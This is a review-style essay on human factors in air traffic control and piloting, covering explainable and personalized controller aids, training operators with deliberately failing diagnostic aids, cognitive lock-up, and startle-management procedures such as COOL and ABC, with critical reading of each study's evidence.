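In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans for many aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, both programs highlighted the other traffic that had influenced the decision, and Falcon also drew its planned routes.

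The highlighting helped the controllers find faults. For example, Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers considered this too cautious because the difference was only 12 knots. Falcon's plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret. The controllers' trust depended on whether the programs controlled traffic competently, and one controller described becoming more negative each time a program made the same kind of mistake. Procter and colleagues did not compare these displays with a version that hid the reasons, so their study shows how controllers use explanations but does not show how much the explanations improve decisions.

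The time available also limits how much an aid can usefully explain. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program that lets controllers replay, step by step, how it dealt with each conflict. Its designers intend this for training and for checking the program's choices afterward, because so much detail would be a needless burden during routine work. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots. The pilots wanted reasons when a system's advice differed from their own view, but they worried much more that the system would add to their work when a situation became too complex for it.

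### When the advice is wrong

All the advice in Westin's experiments was safe, but real aids make mistakes. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment on the simpler task of deciding whether two aircraft will come too close. Twenty-four participants made 2,400 decisions each, some unaided and some with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. Compared with working unaided, they were more accurate when the aid was right, but slower and less accurate when it was wrong.

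The researchers explained this with an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for each answer builds up until one answer reaches a threshold and the person gives that answer. The results suggested that advice slowed the build-up for the opposite answer. If the aid wrongly reported no conflict, evidence for a conflict still accumulated, but more slowly, which made a late or wrong response more likely. Advice alone was not enough to reach the threshold, so the participants still had to look at the aircraft. This is a milder failure than blindly obeying the aid, but wrong advice can still mislead people who check the aircraft themselves.

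The aid in that experiment was not fitted to its users, and none of these studies tested whether people catch fewer errors in advice that resembles their own thinking. As a rough illustration, suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 right and 10 wrong, and fitting the advice to the controller raises acceptance from 56.6 to 75.0 percent, as in the first experiment. If acceptance rises equally for right and wrong advice, the controller accepts about 16.6 more correct pieces and 1.8 more wrong ones.

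Matching advice to the controller's own solution is worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong piece of advice is less than nine times the benefit of accepting a correct one. This condition is hard to meet in air traffic control, because a controller who rejects good advice usually has another safe solution and loses some time, whereas one who accepts bad advice may bring two aircraft too close together. Controllers would probably spot some of the bad advice, which would make matching more worthwhile, but they might find errors harder to spot when the advice looks like their own work.

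Advice fitted to a controller can also repeat the controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller chooses an unsafe solution once in 100 conflicts and an independent aid does so once in 50. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 5,000 conflicts. When only one is wrong, their disagreement gives the controller a reason to look again. An aid that copied the controller perfectly would make the same unsafe choice once in 100 conflicts, and no disagreement would prompt the controller to reconsider. The rejections that designers want to reduce therefore result partly from having a second opinion.

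MAHALO's own description of its aims obscures this problem by treating the controller's preference as the right answer. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts aids by whether they match the controller and whether they are transparent. It calls an aid with both qualities the "Perfect AI", which is "doing the right thing". It calls a transparent aid that does not match "Peculiar", although this is the useful aid when the controller is wrong.

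Westin warns that a personalized system can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs, and suggests that the benefits may be greatest while a new aid is being introduced. Explanations carry a similar risk. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) cites evidence that a well-designed explanation can win acceptance and also conceal the automation's errors. Training with aids that fail is meant to counter automation bias, but designers should also avoid making bad advice more persuasive.

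Researchers could use the recording method to measure the risk. They could replay a controller's own solution after moving a third aircraft into its path, making it unsafe, and compare it with an equally unsafe solution from a colleague. If controllers accepted their own more often, that would confirm the objection. Running the test in light and heavy traffic would also show whether busy controllers accept more bad advice along with the good.

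Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the controller would set a few preferences, such as the distance to keep between aircraft, and the program would look for the best solution within those limits instead of copying the controller's whole approach. It could still suggest turning an aircraft the controller had not considered, or warn of a conflict the controller had missed. The researchers have not yet tested whether controllers would accept such advice more readily, or notice when it was wrong.

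## Training operators with aids that fail

The simplest protection against wrong advice is to warn operators that an aid can be wrong and that they should check it. This warning has little effect once they have seen the aid give many correct answers in a row. Some researchers therefore make the aid fail during practice, so that trainees see for themselves why they should check it.

Training operators with aids that fail is meant to reduce complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. However, practice with an aid that works gives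 people more reason to trust it, so practice with one that fails might have a different effect.

### Practicing with faults the aid misses

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally runs by itself. When something fails, such as a valve or a sensor, an aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for only ten seconds. The researchers use these clicks to measure how much each person checks.

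If the aid misses a fault, an operator who relies on the alarm may not notice that anything is wrong. If it names the wrong fault, the operator may order the wrong repair. Researchers call the first an omission error and the second a commission error.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied practice with a diagnostic aid that misses faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session, then practiced with the aid on ten faults on another day. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail, but it failed for only half of them, missing two of the ten faults. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

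The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the 10th and the 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned, and practiced with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
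| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice made a large difference to the first missed fault. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, which leaves out two of the 23 participants. Even if both had narrowed the gap, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 percent of the time.

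By the second miss, the students who had only received a warning had caught up. They seem to have learned as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in practice. The training therefore helped only with the first miss, but that matters where failures are rare, because an operator may meet only one.

Every participant had the same two side tasks, recording a reading once a minute and clicking on a symbol as soon as it appeared. Bahner and colleagues did not vary the load or report how well people did these tasks. Students who had practiced with misses opened about a third more readings while nothing seemed to be wrong, and the extra checking may have taken time from the side tasks.

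### Learning that does not carry over

Practice with misses did not make the students more careful about diagnoses. The two groups had equal error rates on the 14th fault, but this is weak evidence because both had already experienced two misses during the test. The number of readings they checked during the first nine faults is a fairer comparison, and it did not differ either. Seventy-four percent of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis even though the aid had recently missed two faults.

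In an earlier Berlin experiment with the opposite design, summarized by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who received wrong diagnoses during practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned about them. They did not check the system more often while the aid was reporting no fault, though this finding is less certain because it came from an exploratory analysis.

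In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the function that had failed. Earlier work by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had suggested that distrust spreads from one function of a system to others. For simple alarms, researchers similarly distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. In 2008 they still disagreed about whether false alarms and misses affect the two independently.

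The trainees had good reason to trust the aid's diagnoses, because every diagnosis it gave in the practice with misses was correct. Bahner and colleagues consider such precise trust desirable in itself. They conclude that training should include failures of every function the operator relies on.

A later experiment tested whether people retain the lesson after a week's break. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours in a simulated process-control environment. For one group the aid always worked, for another it missed faults, and for a third it detected faults but misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had practiced with misses were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, which agrees with the Berlin results. The experiment did not compare levels of load.

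Wrong diagnoses also caused far more errors than misses did, so if there is time to practice only one kind of failure, wrong diagnoses seem the better choice, at least for aids like these. Trust differed by type of training, but those differences disappeared during the test.

### How long one failure helps

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined how the effect of a failure changes as the aid goes on working correctly. In the second of their two experiments, 88 engineering students used a version of the AutoCAMS aid that also carried out the repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many people followed that last diagnosis:

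| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, an earlier failure reduced the error rate from 20 percent to 5 percent. Chance would produce a difference this large about 2 percent of the time according to the test Manzey and colleagues used, and about 5 percent according to Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small numbers.

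Nearly all of the difference comes from people who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. Manzey and colleagues found no reliable effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with so few errors they could easily have missed a real effect. The errors therefore do not show that the benefit lasted even to the end of a two-hour session.

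The evidence from checking is better. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had experienced an early failure checked 97 percent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the gap did not shrink. The students who experienced the failure trusted the aid much less afterward, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as carefully as before. A trust questionnaire could therefore mislead an instructor who used it to decide when trainees needed a refresher.

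More thorough checking did not take reliably longer, and the load was the same for everyone. Manzey and colleagues do not report how well students who had experienced a failure did on their side tasks, or whether they also rejected correct diagnoses more often. Such rejections would matter in practice, because an aid that fails far more often in training than at work could teach operators to dismiss good advice.

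### Looking at the evidence without seeing it

Training that gets people to check more will not prevent every error. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's last diagnosis, which was wrong, six had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other five had. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student decided and asked what they had seen. Only one of the five could report the readings that contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

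The other four remembered the readings wrongly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, since these students had checked the readings without taking them in. The students might instead have read the values correctly and later misremembered them to fit the diagnosis, but only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar gaps in memory.

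The first experiment showed the same pattern in more people. Of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. Those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Instructors who count only whether trainees open the right displays would pass many people who are not really checking the diagnosis. Instructors could instead ask trainees, before they open a reading, to state what it should be if the diagnosis is correct, although neither experiment tested this.

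### Aids that do more, and handing the task back

The first experiment mainly compared aids that took over different amounts of the work. The 56 students, in four groups of 14, worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, three of the groups had an aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis once, near the end. None of the students had seen the aid fail before.

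| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Aid also carries out the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the correct repair order | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid helped most while it worked. Students who used it also rated their workload lower and immediately got better at the side task of recording carbon dioxide levels. They were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis, but they more often skipped the most laborious checks, which required operating the system to tell two possible faults apart. Manzey and colleagues measured workload by questionnaire but did not vary it separately from the type of aid.

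In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The aids lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 36 percentage points when they were wrong and raised it from about 91 percent to nearly 100 when they were right. At those rates, an aid has to be right about 80 percent of the time to improve diagnosis overall. Training that made people less likely to follow wrong diagnoses would lower that threshold.

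These error rates differ greatly between experiments. In the second experiment, only 20 percent of students followed the first wrong diagnosis they received, compared with 43 percent of students who had an aid in the first experiment. One possible reason is that the second experiment included two practice sessions instead of one. Comparisons between trained and untrained groups are therefore meaningful only within the same experiment.

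When the aids were switched off for the last block, students in all groups could still diagnose faults. But the students whose aid had carried out the actions kept the oxygen level slightly less stable than they had in the first block, while those who had carried out the actions themselves had improved considerably. The difference was statistically reliable only after Manzey and colleagues combined the two less automated groups, and they call the evidence weak. They also point out that skills at work fade over months and years, so a laboratory study lasting a few hours may understate the loss.

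Handing a task back to the operator from time to time could help preserve such skills. It can also improve monitoring. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found in 1996 that people supervising an automated task noticed more of the automation's failures after doing the task by hand for a while. Their participants had other tasks to do at the same time, but the study compared people who got the task back with people who did not, rather than different levels of load. The vigilance-triggered system that Di Flumeri and colleagues tested used a similar idea.

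An operator can take the task back from the automation during ordinary work, whereas practice with failures requires someone to stage a malfunction. The operator then works without the automation's help for a time, so this method suits quiet periods better than busy ones.

None of these experiments tested whether practice with failures still helps when the operator becomes busier. This is a serious gap because Parasuraman and Manzey identify competing tasks as the condition under which complacency occurs. A trainee who has learned to check every diagnosis may stop doing so when several other tasks need attention. Repeating the Berlin experiments with easy and hard versions of the side tasks would show whether this happens.

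### Staying with the first failure

When several things fail in succession, operators can also stay with the first failure and leave later ones unattended. Researchers call this "cognitive lock-up". *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study of it by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center.

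Jipp tested the reaction time, working memory and sustained attention of 85 students, who then monitored displays similar to those in an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and then an engine failed. Students with better working memory corrected the first failure quickly and turned to the second one sooner. Working memory and sustained attention both had more influence at the second failure than at the first.

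This is a correlation, and Jipp did not train anyone. People with good working memory may have many other advantages that help them handle failures, and training someone to score higher on a memory test would not necessarily give them those advantages. The press release mentions no comparison of easy and hard conditions. The second failure presumably added to the students' load, but it also always came later, so the effect of load is hard to separate from the effect of order.

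Jipp proposed several remedies besides training, including automation that ranks failures by urgency and shows the operator which to handle first. This would also help people with poor working memory. But it could mislead operators when the automation does not account for the whole situation, as happened to the crew of Qantas flight 32.

### Memory training, meditation and brain stimulation

In their 2019 review of perseveration, Dehais and colleagues argue more broadly for training general mental abilities. Rehearsing emergencies, as airlines do in simulators, gives operators more automatic responses to fall back on under stress, but instructors cannot rehearse every possible situation. Training working memory and mental flexibility might prepare operators for situations nobody foresaw.

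The argument depends partly on a study of pilots who took a card-sorting test with a hidden rule that kept changing. Pilots who made more errors on the test were also more likely to continue a simulated landing in bad weather. This is another correlation. The evidence on working memory is inconsistent, since working memory did not predict which of the 13 simulator pilots missed the most alarms.

Dehais and colleagues cite studies in which people improved on memory tests after five weeks of training, or became mentally more flexible after practicing several tasks at once. Meta-analyses give little reason to expect such gains to transfer to an operator's real work. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016), for example, found that working-memory training improved performance on similar tasks, but they found no convincing benefit for less closely related abilities when the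 comparison group had also received some training. If practice with misses does not even make people check the same aid's diagnoses, memorizing sequences on a screen probably would not teach a pilot to abandon a landing.

Brain stimulation raises the same question and others. The usual method passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, often over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region that Dehais and colleagues associate with perseveration. Studies have reported gains in attention, vigilance and working memory, and two found that people became better at switching between rules. But those two studies had only about 30 participants, divided among several conditions, and no long-term follow-up. People also vary greatly in how they respond to stimulation. Dehais and colleagues advise caution and raise ethical concerns about stimulating healthy people.

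The equipment is portable, so stimulation could in principle begin when sensors detect a lapse. But most detections would probably be false alarms, so the equipment would mainly stimulate brains that were working normally.

The review describes one flight-simulator test in which pilots who had taken donepezil, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, for 30 days were slightly but reliably better at retaining complex procedures and dealing with emergencies. Dehais and colleagues do not recommend the drug, because of possible side effects and the ethics of medicating healthy workers.

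They consider meditation a more reasonable approach, citing a 2009 study by Adam Moore and Peter Malinowski that linked mindfulness to mental flexibility. But that study compared people who already meditated with people who did not, so it cannot show that meditation made them more flexible. Meditation has few risks, and an operator might have other reasons to take it up, but the review cites no trial in which it stopped anyone from persevering with a bad plan. The review also presents no evidence that any of these remedies still works as an operator's load increases.

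Greater flexibility may not always be an advantage either. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack (2025) tested 48 people, about a quarter of whom had flying experience, on four simultaneous tasks modeled on flying. The main task was keeping a cursor on target with a joystick. In some runs, the researchers told participants that the weather was stormy and asked them to concentrate on this task. In others, they said the weather was good and asked participants to treat all the tasks equally. After each trial, participants received a score based on how often their eyes had moved between tasks. Few moves earned a high score in a storm, and many moves did so in good weather.

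The experimenters also varied whether the main task was fully automated, automated but failing half the time, or manual. This changed participants' workload but confounded it with the automation's reliability. When the automation failed, people who were concentrating on the main task took over more accurately, but on the other tasks they responded correctly to about 13 percent fewer of the instrument signals and 16 percent fewer of the radio calls. When the automation worked reliably, people who spread their attention did better overall.

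Stasch and Mack used instructions and feedback to set people's focus, which took minutes instead of weeks. Their result suggests teaching operators to spread their attention while the automation works and to concentrate on the failed task when they have to take over. But an operator who concentrates too long risks cognitive lock-up, so the training would also have to teach operators when to spread their attention again.

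## Training airline pilots for surprises

Airline pilots practice engine failures and other emergencies throughout their careers, but many automation surprises come from systems that are working as designed. To anticipate these surprises, pilots need an accurate mental model of the automation, which means understanding what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested these models with a questionnaire. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a correctly working autopilot or flight computer did something unexpected, and 178 of the questionnaires were complete and clear enough to use. Each pilot explained three of these five events:

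| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centerline | The turn was too sharp for the bank angle the autopilot uses | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a new, lower altitude | The autopilot was already in its capture mode and did not respond to the new setting | 49% |
| Flew straight on after takeoff, although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot holds the takeoff track up to a preset height | 48% |
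| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the aircraft stayed on its last heading | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | Its position, height and speed made the limits impossible to meet | 21% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but those figures seem to be numbers of pilots.

Mauro and colleagues point out that a pilot flying by hand would also overshoot the beam after a turn that sharp, which makes the first event easy to understand. Manual flying has no equivalent of a capture mode or a locked takeoff track. The last two events depend on flight computer calculations that pilots cannot see.

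Rank, flying hours and the source of automation training did not reliably predict how well pilots explained the events, even though the captains had flown 10,854 hours on average and the first officers 2,418. Pilots who considered the flight computer predictable gave better explanations, though they may have found it predictable because they understood it.

The scores may understate what pilots know about their own aircraft, because some events might not apply to the type they flew, and a blank answer counted as wrong. The scores may also overstate how well pilots would understand these events in flight, because they answered in a discussion session with no aircraft to fly. Mauro and colleagues did not tally the wrong explanations, so the survey shows which behaviors pilots misunderstand but not their most common misconceptions. A pilot who cannot explain the missed turn presumably assumes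 that the autopilot will turn whenever someone selects a heading.

Mauro and colleagues blame training that teaches pilots little more than which buttons to press. They want pilots to learn how each mode works, much as Trippe and Mauro had proposed, including what the automation will do if it fails to reach a target. They did not test such training. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published trial that taught airline pilots how the modes work and tested them again months later.

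### Emergencies that don't look like the drill

Pilots can also have trouble with emergencies they have practiced. In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on a series of emergencies in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release on the study, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances. A 2023 review of research on startle and surprise by Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, lists the emergencies as a stall, windshear and an engine failure on takeoff. Pilots responded more slowly and less often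 correctly when surprised.

The pilots had the necessary skills, since they used them in the familiar version. Geven argues that they had never practiced recognizing an emergency in its different forms, because in a typical drill everyone knows what is coming and when. This explanation is plausible, but the study tested the results of existing drills and did not compare them with a better kind of drill. An unexpected emergency may be harder to handle however people train for it.

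### Half an hour of unpredictable practice

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, made that comparison in 2018 with 20 airline pilots. They assigned the pilots to two groups at random, then moved three to balance the groups. The pilots flew a motion simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which handles very differently from an airliner.

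Both groups flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour of flying in total. Six were takeoffs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four were low passes with an engine failure. In the predictable group, the researchers announced each failure and explained the right response beforehand, and the pilots repeated almost identical runs. In the varied group, the researchers mixed the types of run and changed the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the failure after the first run of each pair.

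The main test was a circuit at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost 80 percent of its effect. Below 80 knots, the controls could not counter the uneven thrust from the two engines, so adding power on the good engine would roll the aircraft further. The pilots had practiced handling uneven thrust, but nobody had shown them how to land in this condition. They could keep the speed high until touchdown, or use little power and descend more steeply.

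| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed elsewhere | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Correctly announced the engine failure | 9 of 10, after 22 seconds | 8 of 10, after 21 seconds |
| Correctly announced the rudder failure | 5 of 10, after 11 seconds | 7 of 10, after 24 seconds |

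The probability of a difference in landings this large is about 0.005 by Fisher's exact test. Three pilots in the predictable group added power as the aircraft rolled, which made the problem worse.

Pilots in the varied group did not identify the failures reliably sooner, although Geven's explanation suggests they would. Fewer of them named the rudder failure at all. The group does seem to have gained a better grasp of how thrust, speed and the controls affect one another, and its pilots rated the events as easier to understand.

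Before the main test, every pilot also flew a circuit in which the displayed airspeed gradually fell below the true airspeed. The researchers included it to check that the groups were otherwise comparable. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136 seconds, but the difference was not reliable. The times give no clear sign that varied practice with engines and rudders helps pilots recognize a misleading instrument. The Berlin students had similarly learned to distrust only the function that had failed during practice. But with nine usable times in each group, the airspeed comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

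The researchers tested everyone straight after practice, so the benefit might fade before a pilot needs it. They also did not vary the workload or give the pilots a separate task to measure their spare attention. The varied runs were both less predictable and more diverse than the others. An airline would want to know which difference matters more, because an instructor can withhold information without extra work, but preparing more scenarios takes time.

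### Breathe, look, think, act

Varied practice prepares pilots for a range of related problems. Another approach is to teach them a short procedure for any startling event, with an acronym to help them remember the steps.

Diarra and colleagues define startle as a fast physical reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event, and surprise as a response to a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive. A loud bang can startle pilots even when they expect it, and a slow instrument fault can surprise them without startling them. The review cites research in which startle disrupted simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and impaired thinking for 30 to 60 seconds.

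Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a procedure called COOL:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice how hard you are pushing or pulling on the controls.
2. **Observe.** Read out the pitch, speed, bank angle, altitude and vertical speed, and say what the aircraft is doing.
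3. **Outline.** Work out what is wrong. If the cause is unclear, describe the behavior, such as "controllability issue in pitch".
4. **Lead.** Say what you are going to do, and do it.

Airlines already had procedures for making decisions in an emergency, but those begin with a diagnosis. A startled pilot may be unable to make one, because stress takes up the working memory needed to find a new explanation for what is happening. COOL therefore addresses the pilot's physical state first. The pilot then reads out the basic instruments to get an overview of the situation before considering the cause, which should help prevent tunnel vision and hasty reactions.

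The procedure has the same aim as a cognitive countermeasure, but the pilot, rather than the interface, has to start it. A pilot with attentional tunneling may not remember to do so. Remembering was easy in the trial because a note listing the steps was attached to the control column and the pilots knew the researchers were testing the procedure.

### Better decisions and worse flying

Twenty-four airline pilots each flew the simulated light aircraft alone. All heard a 10-minute briefing on startle and surprise. Half then had another 10 minutes on COOL and practiced it in five training flights, while the other half flew the same five flights without practicing it. Assignment to the groups was random except for four changes to balance them.

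Four test flights followed. In one, only the right wing's flap extended, which rolled the aircraft. In another, cargo broke loose during takeoff and slid toward the tail, forcing the nose up. The other two involved a false stall warning after a bird strike and an airspeed indicator that read too low. Poor visibility, crosswinds, an unfamiliar area and demands for precise landings added to the load in both groups. The researchers scored each pilot on a list of appropriate actions:

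| Average | With COOL | Without COOL | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% | 0.02 |
| Identifying the problem | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% | 0.005 |
| Mental effort, 0 to 150 | 63.6 | 53.0 | 0.10 |
| Anxiety, 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.12 |

The pilots with COOL made better decisions but didn't understand the cause any better. Eight of the 12 avoided extending the flaps fully when only one side was working, compared with five of the others. After the cargo shift, five of 11 flew higher than the assigned altitude to leave a margin for error, compared with one of 11 without COOL. Pilots with COOL also flew a longer final approach more often when the airspeed indicator was faulty, but this could have been either deliberate caution or a delay because they were busy with the procedure.

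The pilots with COOL also had more trouble controlling the aircraft. When the flap stuck, all 12 pilots without COOL kept the bank angle below 40 degrees, but only eight of those with COOL did. Eleven pilots without it kept a safe speed before landing, compared with seven with it. When the cargo slid back and the nose rose too far, six of 10 pilots with COOL took more than 10 seconds to bring the nose back down, compared with two of eight without it.

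Distraction explains part of this. The researchers had told the pilots that flying the aircraft always came before the procedure, and all had agreed. But in the cargo flight, eight pilots in the COOL group had an upset and a usable recording, and five of them began reading out instruments before they had recovered. One took a deep breath and started the readout while the nose was more than 30 degrees up and the stall warning was sounding. The recordings from the other flights show much less of this, so something else must explain the lower speeds before landing, perhaps the extra effort of talking through each step.

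A step-by-step aid adds to a pilot's workload because it is itself a task. The pilot has to recall the steps, judge when to begin, speak, and keep track of where they left off, all when they have the least attention to spare. Effort and anxiety ratings were also higher with the procedure, even though it was meant to calm people, but neither difference was reliable.

Which of the two effects matters more depends on the situation. Taking a deep breath at cruising altitude does little harm, while a few seconds' delay just after takeoff can be fatal. But a bad decision can be as dangerous as a slow reaction. One pilot without COOL extended the flaps fully after the cargo shift and lost control of the aircraft.

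### A shorter version, and use at work

In *Easy as ABC*, Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the benefit and remove the distraction. Their procedure has three steps: Aviate (stabilize the flight path), Breathe, and Check the instruments. Pilots don't have to read the instruments aloud. The researchers taught the procedure to 13 of 25 airline pilots and tested all 25 in the flap and cargo flights from the earlier trial.

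The ABC procedure had no reliable effect on effort, stress or the one decision Piras and colleagues scored, which was whether the pilot avoided the normal landing flaps. After the cargo shift, two of 13 pilots with ABC selected those flaps, compared with five of 12 without it, a gap that chance would produce about 20 percent of the time. With the stuck flap, the groups hardly differed. The researchers did not report how well pilots controlled the aircraft in the first seconds, so the trial does not show whether putting "Aviate" first solved the problem it was meant to solve.

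Pilots rated ABC as more useful (7.0) than an earlier group had rated COOL in the cargo flight (5.2). But the COOL group used a five-point scale and the ABC group used a ten-point scale, and Piras and colleagues do not explain how they made the ratings comparable.

Pilots also might not use such a procedure outside an experiment. In the COOL trial, they completed all four steps about 90 percent of the time. But in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019), 38 pilots watched a video about a similar method during their airline's regular simulator training, and only seven used it in the scenario that followed. Many doubted that it suited the scenario or their work.

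Another procedure, the "reset method", has been in airline use since 2017, according to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*. Halldale's *First Look* reports that several pilots found it too long, and that they sat back and relaxed their muscles much less often than they used the other steps. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) also surveyed airline pilots about their experience with a method of this kind. Surveys can show which steps pilots use and value, but not whether those steps led to better decisions.

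### What regulators and Airbus changed

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 added urgency to changes already partly under way. One was upset prevention and recovery training, which teaches pilots to avoid and recover from stalls, steep banks and other dangerous attitudes. Rosenkrans (2013) reported that international standards for this training were nearly complete after four years of intensive work based on knowledge from the late 1990s. Some airlines had adopted the training voluntarily, and some of their pilots praised it. In 2015 the US and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, published documents on upset and loss-of-control training that also addressed startle and surprise.

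The other main change was evidence-based training. Airbus' *Training Pilots for Resilience* traces it to a review of recurrent training that the airline association IATA began in 2007, two years before the accident. Reviewers used flight data, safety reports and observations of crews to identify the situations pilots face. The International Civil Aviation Organization published the resulting manual in 2013.

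Traditional training works through a list of tasks, such as landing with one engine. Evidence-based training instead develops a limited set of competencies, such as workload management and problem solving, across varied situations. It aims to build resilience, which EASA defines as a crew member's ability to "recognize, absorb and adapt to disruptions". Airbus now lets instructors choose among several scenarios in each course for a new aircraft type, so that crews cannot predict what will happen. This practice fits the results of the 2018 trial.

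Airbus cites the crew of an A300 cargo aircraft as an example of resilience. After a missile strike disabled all the aircraft's hydraulics, the captain steered with engine thrust alone and landed safely. But he remembered an earlier crew who had done the same, so the case supports teaching pilots about specific accidents as much as it supports training general competencies.

Airbus gives no figures on whether crews who train this way handle surprises better. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* describes a project that set out to measure how well startle training works, including its effects on reaction times and recovery. Pilots in the project's simulator tests rated the procedure they learned 8.3 out of 10 and called out more observations. However, Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots' task was to carry out the procedure properly, not to make the best decisions. An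 article in the air-safety magazine HindSight still cites the project, alongside the COOL trial, as evidence that such methods can improve decisions. The COOL trial is much better evidence for that, but it also found the loss of immediate control.

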